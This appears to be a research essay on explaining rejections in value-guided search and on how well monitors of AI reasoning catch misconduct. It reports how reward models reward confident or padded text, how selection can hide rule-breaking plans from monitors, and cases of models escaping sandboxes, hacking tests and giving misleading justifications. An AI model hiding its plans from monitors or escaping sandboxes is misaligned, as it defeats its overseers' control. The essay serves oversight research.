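"Reason" can also mean two things. The *cause* of a score is whatever in the text raised or lowered it. A *justification* is a fact about the branch that makes the score deserved. For example, a hesitant phrase might have caused the 0.69, while a good justification might be that asking for the expected date is unnecessary because the test already states it.

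The cause of a high score can be clear even when the score isn't justified. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its study of reward models, which score chatbot answers during training and usually have the same design as a value model. One answer to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 worked through the steps and concluded that v = 24, and another just stated v = 4. Both are wrong, since v = −1, but the reward model gave the first 4.812 and the second 2.391. The step-by-step explanation helped cause the higher score, even though it led to a wrong answer. Removing it from the first answer lowered that answer's score by 3.586 points, and adding one to the second raised its score by 1.312.

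### Editing the branch and scoring it again

Suppose the "ask the user" branch includes the sentence "I may be misreading this test." An investigator deletes that sentence, scores the branch again and gets 0.74, which would have been enough to beat "fix the parser". Scores don't vary between runs, so the rise is not random noise.

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) call an edit "counterfactual" if it reverses the model's preference and "semifactual" if it doesn't. Their method only requires submitting texts and reading the scores, so it works even when the model's weights are secret.

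When the gap is only 0.02, many edits might reverse the preference, so the investigator should also try about twenty rewordings that keep the meaning. If half of them raise the branch's score above 0.71, the hedging sentence explains the rejection no better than the choice of synonyms does. The investigator can also add the hedging sentence to the "fix the parser" branch and see whether that branch's score falls.

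A study by He and colleagues tested explanations for the preferences of three reward models. A language model read two answers and proposed a behaviour that might explain the preference. Another model then added that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. When GPT-4o proposed the explanations, both edits changed the score as predicted for only 35% to 38% of them. An explainer trained on the results of such edits reached 38% to 48%, and an older method from Jiang and colleagues, which uses a fixed list of 15 attributes, reached 19% to 23%. Yet GPT-4o's explanations pointed to the preferred answer 75% to 79% of the time. An explanation based on comparing a pruned branch with the selected one can therefore fit the result but be wrong about its cause.

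Edits also tend to change more than one thing. In another example from He and colleagues, the user asked why waves are always on land. A poor answer's score rose from −4.156 to −1.688 when an edit added a question about which type of wave the user meant. The same edit removed an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, which may account for part of the gain. Deleting a similar clarifying question from a better answer lowered its score only from 4.625 to 4.312.

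In *EST-PRM*, the study closest to guided search, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) edited 4,687 mathematical solutions without changing their answers and rescored them with five process reward models. Adding words such as "clearly" raised the score by more than 10% in 3% to 14% of solutions, depending on the model. Adding steps that only restated earlier ones did so in up to 48% of solutions, and reordering steps did so in up to 33%. The hedging example is therefore plausible, although its 7% rise is below the study's 10% threshold, and for some models restated steps would be a more likely cause of such a rise.

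Padding can raise a score by arithmetic alone if the score of a path is the average of its step scores. Adding $m$ steps with an average of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ to $k$ steps with an average of $\bar r$ changes the path's score by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r\right).$$

If four steps average 0.69, adding one restatement that scores 0.94 raises the average to 0.74, even if the scores of the original steps stay the same. When a system averages step scores this way, the investigator needs to compare the individual step scores as well as the overall score.

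Researchers can also edit the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that truncating the question changed reward models' scores less than any other edit, while altering its numbers or removing reasoning steps changed them considerably. This suggests that the models rewarded coherence more than answering the question. A value model with the same bias might score "ask the user" about the same whether or not the user had invited questions.

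### Looking inside the value model

Because the score is a weighted sum, an investigator with access to the weights can split it exactly into contributions from the parts of the network. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) did this for two reward models with 64 parts each. To test whether the contributions were also causes, Nadaf replaced each part's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the other answer and recomputed the score. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. In one comparison, the part that contributed the most, 5.60 points, was in the last layer, and replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the activity of a part in the first layer had an effect of 30.31.

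Nadaf tested only three pairs of answers per model, and a large effect in the first layer is unsurprising because replacing activity there is close to replacing the text. Even so, a list of contributions clearly does not identify causes. The causal test also takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for the contributions, so comparing the nine pruned candidates in the failing-test example with the winners of their steps would take about four and a half hours.

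Knowing which layer mattered would not tell a programmer much. A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a property people can name, such as hedging, from the hidden states. Its success shows that the information is present, but *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that probes can detect features a model does not use. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 64 models that evaluate text and found that probes sometimes recovered the right preference when the model's verdict was wrong. The gain had a correlation of 0.90 with how well surface features alone predicted the human labels, and the probes had no advantage on two tasks without such cues.

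Changing the hidden state gives better evidence than reading it, but it can also mislead. Nadaf extracted a direction in the hidden state for each of six concepts. Adding the "hedging" direction raised one model's score by 0.71 per unit, and adding the "confidence" direction raised it by 0.77. These similar effects are odd because the concepts are near-opposites, and the same model scored confident wording lower in two pairs of actual texts. All six directions raised the score by similar amounts, so they may have captured some general quality that the examples shared. An investigator who relied on the hedging direction might conclude that hedging had helped "ask the user", when deleting the sentence showed that it had hurt.

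A sparse autoencoder finds the features without a list of concepts to start from. It is a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and strength $f_i$, the score is approximately

$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^{\top}d_i) + \text{constant}.$$

A hedging feature with a strength of 2 and a weight of −0.025 would lower the score by 0.05, as much as the sentence did in the example. *SAFER* (2025) used this technique to find safety-related features in a trained reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) built the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score comes from a small number of features.

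People still have to work out what each feature represents. In the data behind *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), the high-reward solutions were longer than the low-reward ones, so a feature that appears to detect good reasoning may only detect length. These studies also examine models that score or compare complete texts. To investigate a branch pruned partway through, a researcher would need to trace the step scores of process reward models, which Nadaf's software does not yet do.

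### Completing the branch many times

Rollouts test whether a score was accurate. If the policy completes a branch $n$ times and its true success rate is $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 16 rollouts and a rate near 0.7, this is about 0.115, nearly six times the gap between the two leading candidates. The earlier figure of about 4,200 rollouts comes from making the gap of 0.02 equal to two standard errors:

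$$n = \frac{4\,(0.71\times0.29+0.69\times0.31)}{0.02^2} \approx 4{,}200$$

Even with that many rollouts of each candidate, if the true rates are 0.71 and 0.69, the measured gap will reach two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 8,500 rollouts of each candidate, or 17,000 in total for one choice. Larger gaps take far fewer rollouts to check. For "rewrite the module", which scored 0.40, the two-standard-error formula gives 19 rollouts of each candidate.

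"Ask the user" is a practical problem because the rollout can't continue until someone answers. A simulated user could reply, but the success rate would then depend partly on how helpful the simulated user was.

A high success rate also doesn't prove that a step was right, as in the earlier example of the arithmetic slip. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 32 to 128 rollouts per step to label training data, with the most for the hardest problems. On hard problems, the policy often failed even after a correct step. To correct for difficulty, the paper divided the success rate after each step by the rate before it and accepted the step if the ratio was at least 0.8. If the policy in the example would succeed 75% of the time before the first step, "fix the parser" gets a ratio of 0.95 and "ask the user" gets 0.92. Both pass, so this rule gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

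Zhao and colleagues then had a language model judge the same steps and discarded every solution in which the judge disagreed with a rollout label. This removed about 51% of their data, so whether a step is likely to succeed and whether it is correct often give conflicting answers about whether a score is justified. Neither standard shows what caused the score. If rollouts showed that "ask the user" succeeded 85% of the time, the investigator would know that the value model had underrated it, but not that a hedging sentence had lowered the score.

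### Having the value model write a critique

A generative process reward model writes a critique of a step before scoring it, so a rejected branch comes with a written explanation. The score is usually the probability that the model assigns, after the critique, to a word such as "yes" or "correct".

The critiques make the scores more accurate. Zhao and colleagues tested their model, GenPRM, on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, if there is one. The benchmark's F1 score balances accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. A 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2 with one critique per step and 80.5 when it averaged eight. The same base model, trained on the same data without critiques, scored 60.0. The best score-only model of about that size in their comparison reached 74.3, and one with 72 billion parameters reached 78.3.

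Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a similar model, ThinkPRM, on about 8,000 step labels. In a beam search on 100 competition problems, the smallest version did about 5 points better than a score-only model built from the same base, even though the score-only model was trained on 712,000 labels.

The main drawback of these critiques is their length. ThinkPRM's are mostly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, so one critique for each of the twelve candidates in the failing-test example would take 12,000 to 60,000 tokens. Averaging eight critiques per candidate would multiply that by eight and make the score harder to explain. If six critiques approve a step and two reject it, no single critique accounts for the final score. Khalifa and colleagues add that the scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them less useful for separating two good plans. The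 model is also more likely to reject a step if it has rejected a previous one.

### Does the critique determine the score?

The reason for a rejection can't necessarily be recovered from a written critique. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a general formula in which the score depends on both the critique and the original steps. A reward model could therefore write that asking would waste the user's time and still base its score on the branch's hesitant wording.

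Removing the critique is a rough test of whether the score depends on it. When GenPRM skipped its written critique and relied only on the code it writes to check a step, its F1 fell from 80.5 to 66.5, so the critique clearly matters. However, *CRoS* (2026) warns that tests of this kind mix two effects, because deleting reasoning also deletes information that the model needs. The drop in F1 therefore does not prove that the score GenPRM gives a step follows the critique's argument.

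A better experiment would keep the branch fixed and change the critique. The investigator could replace "asking would waste the user's time" with "asking would prevent an unwanted change", remove the verdict at the end, and let the model finish the critique and score the branch again. A rise from 0.69 to 0.85 would show that the argument affected the score. The old verdict has to be removed because the model would probably just repeat it.

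The nearest published experiment is in *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), which studies a judge that compares two answers and reasons in vectors instead of words. Changing one criterion in the judge's instructions shifted its preference by 4.58 log-odds on average, enough to move an even choice to 99%. When the researchers kept the original instructions and swapped in only the reasoning produced under the changed criterion, the preference shifted by 2.75 log-odds, enough to move an even choice to 94%. In this judge, the reasoning carried much of the criterion's effect, but apparently not all of it. A written critique might carry more or less.

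Evidence is mixed on whether a judge's written reasoning affects its verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that when a judge opened with a verdict, it reasoned its way to the opposite one in at most 5.5% of cases, so the reasoning mostly accompanied a choice already made. In 924 other cases, the judge did not open with a verdict. When forced to give one immediately, it mostly chose whichever answer came first, and swapping the order of the answers flipped its verdict 89.7% of the time. After the judge had written its reasoning, swapping the order flipped the verdict only 47.5% of the time, so the reasoning contributed something in those cases. Generative process reward models write the critique before the verdict, which should give the critique more chance to affect it.

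A model may also cite a reason that its verdict does not depend on. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) replaced the statute or precedent behind a legal decision with an unrelated one. Across seven models, the verdict changed in 0% to 21.7% of cases on one benchmark and in 30% to 76.7% on two others. Yet when the models had to name the governing authority, they were correct at least two thirds of the time.

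A bad reason can also be the actual cause of a verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two OpenAI models comparing two advertisements that were supposed to fit within 100 characters. Both models chose the one that human experts preferred. The larger model, o3, gave three of the experts' four reasons, including that the other advertisement was too long. The smaller o3-mini gave none of them. It praised the emoji and the label "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. Even the best of the 19 models in the paper recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. The paper treats o3-mini's answer as a right verdict for the wrong reasons. But if the emoji did sway o3-mini, its critique accurately reported the cause of its verdict, even though that cause was a poor justification.

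Training often checks only the verdict, as with the ByteDance judge. Khalifa and colleagues kept a critique for training if its verdicts matched the human labels. *Judging the Justification* (2026) proposes training judges to prefer critiques that are valid and support their own verdicts. That should produce better justifications, but a critique can support a verdict without having caused it.

### One rejection and general habits

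| Method | What it can establish about one rejection | What it can establish about the value model's habits |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and rescore | Whether a passage made the difference, if harmless rewordings do not | Which kinds of edit tend to move scores |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | Which features were present; their effect only if the investigator also changes them | Which features tend to raise or lower scores |
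| Rollouts | Whether the policy does better from the rejected branch; affordable only for large gaps | How accurate the scores are, and on what kinds of branch |
| Written critique | A justification that a reader can check; a cause only if changing the critique changes the score | Which justifications recur, and how well they match people's |

All four need the text of the rejected branch. Patterns in the value model's rejections are easier to establish than the cause of a single rejection, because chance errors average out over many pairs. With 16 rollouts of each candidate, the standard error of the difference between two candidates near 0.7 is about 0.16. Over 1,000 pairs that the value model separated by 0.02, the rollouts' contribution to the standard error of the average difference falls to about 0.005. That could be enough to show whether branches rejected by such small margins are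 usually worse. It would take 32,000 rollouts in total, less than twice the number needed to check one pair properly.

A model's general tendency to score confident wording higher does not show why it rejected a particular branch, though. Even in the most susceptible model that Shihab and colleagues tested, confident wording raised the score by a large amount in only 14% of solutions. An investigator would still have to delete the hedging sentence from "ask the user" and score the branch again to learn whether the hedging had affected its score.

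## What does a monitor miss when it reads only the surviving trace?

AI companies use monitors, usually language models, to read another model's reasoning and actions and flag signs of misconduct. The operator can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or ask a person to review it. OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). How well monitoring works depends on a system's monitorability. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

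*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case for reading the reasoning text. Developers training a reasoning model mostly reward the final answer. The chain of thought affects the reward only by helping to produce that answer, so it may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. Models that cheated in tests often stated that intention in their reasoning, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack".

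Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect such text. The first is necessity. A long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text because in a transformer (the design behind nearly all leading language models), a result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. The second is propensity. Models tend to write out their reasoning even on tasks that don't require it. Korbak and colleagues trust this tendency less because a model could lose it.

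The necessity and propensity arguments both depend on a monitor reading the reasoning the system did, even if the text is incomplete. In a value-guided search, the monitor reads only part of that reasoning. The necessity argument still holds for each candidate, so the surviving trace contains whatever written working its own steps needed. But the monitor never reads the pruned branches, and the comparison between candidates produces no text. The necessity argument does offer some reassurance about the value model, which can't do much step-by-step reasoning if it outputs a score without writing anything. The propensity argument, which relies on the policy's tendency to think out loud, is more vulnerable because a value model can systematically drop the candidates in which the policy does so.

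### How selection changes the numbers

Suppose a policy proposes breaking a rule in 20% of its candidates, and the value model keeps 5% of those and 30% of the rest. Of 1,000 candidates, 200 contain the proposal and 10 of these survive, along with 240 of the other 800. The proposal therefore appears in 10 of 250 surviving traces, or 4%. A monitor that read all eight candidates for one question would see it at least once with probability

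$$1 - 0.8^8 = 0.83.$$

Reading more text also produces more false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent texts, it will flag at least one of eight innocent texts 7.7% of the time. To keep false alarms at 1% per question, the operator would have to cut the rate per text to about 0.13%, which would probably make the monitor miss more real proposals.

The comparison changes when the proposal is rare. Suppose it appears in 0.1% of candidates, the value model filters as before, and the monitor never misses a real case. Over a million questions with one surviving trace each, about 170 traces contain the proposal and the monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms, or about 60 for every real case. If the monitor reads all eight candidates for each question, it finds the proposal on about 8,000 questions and raises false alarms on about 77,000, or about ten for every real case. Reading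 all the candidates creates much more work, but each alarm is more likely to be real.

The 83% figure holds only if the policy is equally likely to propose breaking the rule on every question. Suppose instead that it proposes this 80% of the time on a quarter of the questions and never on the rest. The average is still 20%, but a monitor that reads all eight candidates would find the proposal on only about 25% of questions.

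Selection can also make the monitor see rule-breaking more often than the policy proposes it. If the value model kept 30% of the rule-breaking candidates and 5% of the rest, 60% of surviving traces would contain a proposal to break the rule. In the failing-test example, a value model trained only on whether the tests passed could favor tampering in this way.

### Judging an action and learning a tendency

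The surviving trace may well be enough for a monitor deciding whether to block the next action. The system will run only the selected action, and the monitor can read both that action and the reasoning that led to it. A pruned branch can still occasionally help. For example, the selected candidate might delete a folder of old files, while a pruned candidate included a warning that the folder held the only backup.

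The surviving trace is a much poorer guide to what the policy tends to do. The policy in the example proposes breaking the rule 20% of the time, so an operator who switched off the search to save money would see the violation rate rise from 4% to 20%. Nobody can work out the policy's rate from the surviving traces alone, because a 4% rate could come from a policy that proposes violations 20% of the time and a value model that filters out most of them, or from a policy that proposes them 4% of the time and a value model whose scores are unaffected by violations.

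Reading pruned branches can also give earlier warning. Suppose an agent faces the same odds at every step of a long task. The proposal first reaches the surviving trace after 25 steps on average, when the agent is about to run it. A monitor that reads all eight candidates first sees the proposal after 1.2 steps on average.

After an incident, investigators need a record of the branches a search rejected. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitors. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in.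 Such a replay can test monitors only on recorded activity. If a search had been choosing the agents' actions, a record of only the selected actions could not show whether the policy had already proposed a break-in that the search rejected.

### Are rejected options harmless?

There is a good case for ignoring the branches a search prunes. Sensible people often think of bad options, and others judge them by what they do. In a value-guided search, the policy proposes freely and the value model filters, so a bad proposal with a low score is a sign that the system is working. Developers may also add randomness to vary the candidates, so one strange proposal in eight is weak evidence of a tendency. On this view, the 4% rate is the one that matters because it describes the system people use.

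Alarms about rejected options could do harm if a developer responds by training the policy to stop writing such proposals, because the policy might learn to leave out the words without changing its behaviour. Korbak and colleagues have a similar worry about showing chains of thought to users, since companies might make the text look safe to avoid embarrassment. They don't recommend for or against showing it.

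This argument is convincing about blame and mostly convincing about whether to block an action, but it is less convincing as a prediction of later behavior. A person who decides against stealing usually does so because it is wrong, and will probably decide the same way next week. The value model gave "edit the test" 0.12, but the score doesn't show that it was low because the edit was tampering. Perhaps such edits rarely led to accepted fixes in the model's training data, in which case the score could rise in a setting where they succeed more often.

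Over 10,000 questions with eight candidates each, the policy in the example proposes breaking the rule 16,000 times, and the value model lets 800 of those proposals through. Rejected options are harmless to the extent that the value model continues to reject them, and a monitor needs the rejected text to check this.

### Scorers that favour reassuring text

Korbak and colleagues warn that training can make a chain of thought less informative. Developers may put direct pressure on the text by rewarding its style or steps. Rewarding answers that look good may also put indirect pressure on it, because the same weights produce both the answer and the reasoning. Both kinds of pressure change the policy, but a value model can change what monitors read without changing the policy, by giving higher scores to tidy or reassuring text.

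Take 1,000 candidates again, of which 200 lead to a rule-breaking action. In 160 of these the text openly states the plan, and in 40 it doesn't. Suppose the value model penalises the open statement but not the action, and keeps 5% of the open candidates and 30% of everything else:

| | Candidates written | Candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule and says so | 160 | 8 |
| Breaks the rule without saying so | 40 | 12 |
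| Follows the rule | 800 | 240 |

The text openly states 80% of violations before selection, but only 40% of those in the surviving traces. A monitor that relies on open statements would detect violations in 16% of traces before selection and 3% after, about a fivefold improvement. The true rate falls from 20% to about 8%, while violations that the monitor misses rise slightly, from 4% of traces to 4.6%. The search has made the system safer overall, but by much less than someone relying on the monitor would conclude.

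No published experiment appears to have tested this effect directly. Shihab and colleagues found that confident wording and restated steps could raise the scores of process reward models, which supports the first half of the mechanism. We don't yet know whether monitors then catch fewer violations. Researchers could test this with stored sets of candidates whose actions they had already checked for violations. A monitor would read the selected candidate and a random one from each set, and the researchers would compare the share of violations it caught in the selected candidates with the share it caught in the random ones.

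Selection has a limited effect if nobody trains the policy. As shown earlier, one choice among eight independent candidates can make a text at most eight times as likely, so selection can't produce a kind of text that the policy never writes. The limit is looser when selection is repeated over many steps. It disappears if developers train the policy on the surviving traces, because the policy can then learn to use wording that the value model scores highly.

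Industry guidance has concentrated on training. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends that companies "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'", other things being equal. That wording doesn't cover a value model that only ranks finished text, although such a model could affect a monitor in much the same way.

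Pressure on the text can also help monitors. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for how much information it gives about the model's own output. This training improved monitorability in all three models they tested. The models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to get past a monitor. A value model might use a similar measure to favour informative traces, but this experiment trained the policy and did not test selection.

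### What AISI and OpenAI have found

As recently as March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. AISI was already less confident. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts and concluded that the conditions current oversight depends on are likely to erode unless developers intervene. In a May summary of that work, Taylor (2026) lists more than twenty ways this could happen. He rates the chain of thought as the most informative signal available to monitors and treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum level of oversight.

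AISI's later tests confirmed this. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from 凤凰网科技, gives the main figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

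This weakens the necessity argument for every candidate, kept or discarded. If a policy can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, reading the discarded candidates will also reveal less. The same applies to value models, though many used in published searches are far smaller than Astra.

AISI also measured how often models could break out of a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that read only their actions. It tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, the model succeeded in 45% of the runs it did not refuse, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers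 monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

According to OpenAI figures reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to change how it wrote its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, for chains of roughly 1,000 tokens. The rate was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI said direct pressure on the chain of thought did not cause the decline in monitorability. That leaves indirect pressure as a possible cause.

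OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that better language prediction and some changes in model design improved models' ability to reason without written text, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. According to the Russian business site Инк, models with more control over the text were no better at getting past a monitor in some of OpenAI's tests.

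A monitor can miss more violations when it reads more text. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's account gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the increase. AISI has warned that models from one family may share blind spots, and a plausible written justification may also have led the monitor to overlook violations.

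The 83% in the earlier example is for a monitor that never misses a proposal. If the monitor missed 19% of proposals, it would still catch at least one on 76% of questions by reading all eight candidates. If it missed 51%, it would catch at least one on 56%. Both figures are far above the 2% to 3% from reading only the surviving trace. The gain would be smaller if putting eight innocent-looking justifications in one prompt made the monitor more likely to miss a proposal, so it may be safer to have it read each candidate separately.

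AISI and OpenAI do not present any of these results as a test of a system that chooses among several reasoning paths, so it is unclear whether a parallel mode such as OpenAI's pro mode is easier or harder to monitor than the same model writing a single chain. OpenAI generally uses the ordinary model's safety results as a proxy for Pro's. That practice is doubtful here if the monitor reads only the selected path, because a selector could halve the share of violations acknowledged in the text, as in the example above, without any change to the model OpenAI tested.

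## Does it help if the model searches inside one visible chain of thought?

The simplest remedy is to have one model do the whole search in a single text. In the failing-test example, the model might write that it could ask the user which date order is intended, note that the test already includes the expected date, and then fix the parser. The reader would see the rejected option and a reason for rejecting it. DeepSeek's R1 and many later reasoning models work roughly like this. How much this helps depends on whether the model writes down the options it rejects, whether those passages affect the answer, and whether they stay in the text.

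### Solutions that omit the search

Most written solutions are poor examples for teaching a model to search in its chain of thought. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) point out that textbooks print advanced proofs without the thinking that led to them. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which a line turns about one point of a finite set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and this repeats forever. Contestants had to decide whether some starting line would make every point a pivot infinitely often.

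The solution takes a few sentences and begins with a line that splits the points into roughly equal halves. Only a handful of the about 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools such as convex hulls, which failed, and the few who succeeded first experimented a lot with the geometry. The halving line looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't already know how the argument ends. The solution is easy to find online, but few people discuss why the usual approaches fail.

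Xiang and colleagues write the process as

$$q \to z_1 \to \cdots \to z_K \to (s_1, \ldots, s_n, a),$$

where $q$ is the question, $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the steps of the written solution and $a$ is the answer. The $z$ terms are the thoughts that came first, including the failed ones, and they call this part the *Meta Chain-of-Thought*. A model trained on published solutions sees the question and the finished steps but none of the $z$ terms, so it learns to write as if they had never existed.

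Solution lengths on a set of competition problems provide some evidence for this. Ordinary language models wrote solutions about as long as human ones at every level of difficulty. OpenAI's o1 did the same on the easiest problems but wrote far more on the hard ones, where its lead in accuracy was also generally larger. Xiang and colleagues suspect that o1's training included examples of search.

The final answer can still omit parts of the chain of thought. In a worked example that OpenAI published with o1, the model assumed that a polynomial had a certain form and proved this in its reasoning, but left the proof out of the solution it gave the user.

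### Training on surviving traces

The omission is harder to undo when developers train a model on the output of a search. In a simple version of this, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a model writes a chain of thought for each question, and developers train it only on the chains that reach the right answer.

Suppose developers similarly train a model on the plans kept by the earlier search, in which the policy proposed "fix the parser" half the time and the value model always scored it highest. With four candidates, "fix the parser" makes up 94% of the kept plans. A model that learned to imitate them exactly would propose it 94% of the time without any search. A second round of the same training would raise this to 99.998%.

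The selection is now built into the new model's weights. The model writes one candidate and nothing scores it, so even a complete log of the run would almost never contain any mention of asking the user. The comparison would be recorded only in the training data, and only if the developers had kept the rejected candidates and their scores.

Xiang and colleagues propose Meta-STaR, which trains a model on the search as well as the solution. They expect a model to repeat itself less if it can read its own earlier attempts, and they hope that further training would lead it to new ways of searching. Producing the training examples is expensive. For one mathematics problem, they ran a Monte Carlo tree search that estimated the value of each partial solution from 128 rollouts. A single tree took up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100. The resulting text was repetitive and often abandoned steps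 that had scored as high as 1.0, so many of its changes of direction would have been hard for a reader to explain.

### Stream of Search

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, had already shown that training on failed attempts could help. They used Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with a target that varies. They generated 500,000 search records with twelve hand-written search strategies, and only 57% of the records reached the target. They then trained one 250-million-parameter model on these records and another on 500,000 correct solutions that contained no search. The model trained on search records solved 51.27% of new problems, and the one trained only on correct solutions solved 25.73%.

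Training the search model further on its own successes raised its score by 5 or 6 points. The improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 problems that the original searches had failed on, and about 4% of another 10,000 that none of the twelve strategies could solve.

These texts include abandoned paths but no explanation of them. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left out the scores and the pruning rule so that the model could develop better versions of its own. In one of their examples, the task is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The search record lists five possible first operations, starting with 74 − 44 = 30. The search then explores them in the order first, fifth, second, third, fourth, but the record includes no reason for this order.

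The scoring rule, which measures how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target, explains the order. The five options, in the order explored, have distances of 72, 88, 88, 112 and 112. The clean solution to the same problem starts with 74 + 24 = 98, but this operation leaves a distance of 160, so the search discarded it without writing it down. A text can therefore include many rejected options and still leave out some that the search pruned.

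### Four-in-a-row

Even when a model writes down its alternatives, they may have little effect on its choice. Chen, Li and colleagues tested this with a board game in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026). Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a four-by-nine grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers had 27 models play 1,404 games against one another. Thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers 9,696 complete traces from the other 14.

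GPT-5 read each trace and turned it into a search tree of the moves the model considered. Its trees closely matched those a person drew for 140 of the traces, with an average similarity of 0.956 out of 1. The models looked between 1.0 and 3.5 moves ahead on average, compared with an estimated four to six for human players. Models that considered more first moves tended to win more often, but looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for the number of first moves.

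They then tried to predict each move from its tree. The first formula evaluated only the position right after each candidate move. The second also used the deeper positions, on the assumption that each player would choose the best reply. The first formula predicted better for every model. On turns where the two disagreed and one was right, the first was right 1,236 times and the second 512 times.

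For a more direct test, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the traces from three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by its role and the move it discussed. The researchers then removed some of the paragraphs, marked the reasoning as finished, and had the model choose a move again in at most 64 new tokens. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, because the model could otherwise have copied its answer from them.

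| Removed along with the final decision | Turns on which the move changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The largest unchosen branch | 0.0% to 1.2% |
| The chosen branch | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| The chosen branch, except paragraphs on the move itself | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| The chosen branch, except paragraphs on the move itself and the opponent's replies | 2.1% to 3.7% |

The text clearly matters, because deleting the discussion of the chosen move often changed the move. A short discussion of that move was nearly enough to restore the original choice, and the lookahead added almost nothing. The largest rejected branch had practically no effect. A reader who took the trace literally would probably think the model had chosen its move by comparing it with that branch several moves ahead.

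Chen and colleagues conclude that monitors should not treat such traces as transparent records of deliberation. They are right, but the result for unchosen branches is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing a losing candidate from a best-of-n search doesn't change the winner either, even though the search compared the two. A model that had weighed its options carefully could therefore produce the same 0% to 1.2% result. A better test would rewrite the rejected branch to describe a forced win and check whether the model switched to it.

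The deletion test also keeps the rest of the trace fixed. If a model writes "that move fails, so I should block on the left", the failed move may have led it to consider the block. Deleting the failed move leaves the block in the trace, so the test cannot detect this influence. Detecting it would require having the model rewrite everything after the deleted text. The test covers only three models and one game, and reasoning about code or mathematics may work differently.

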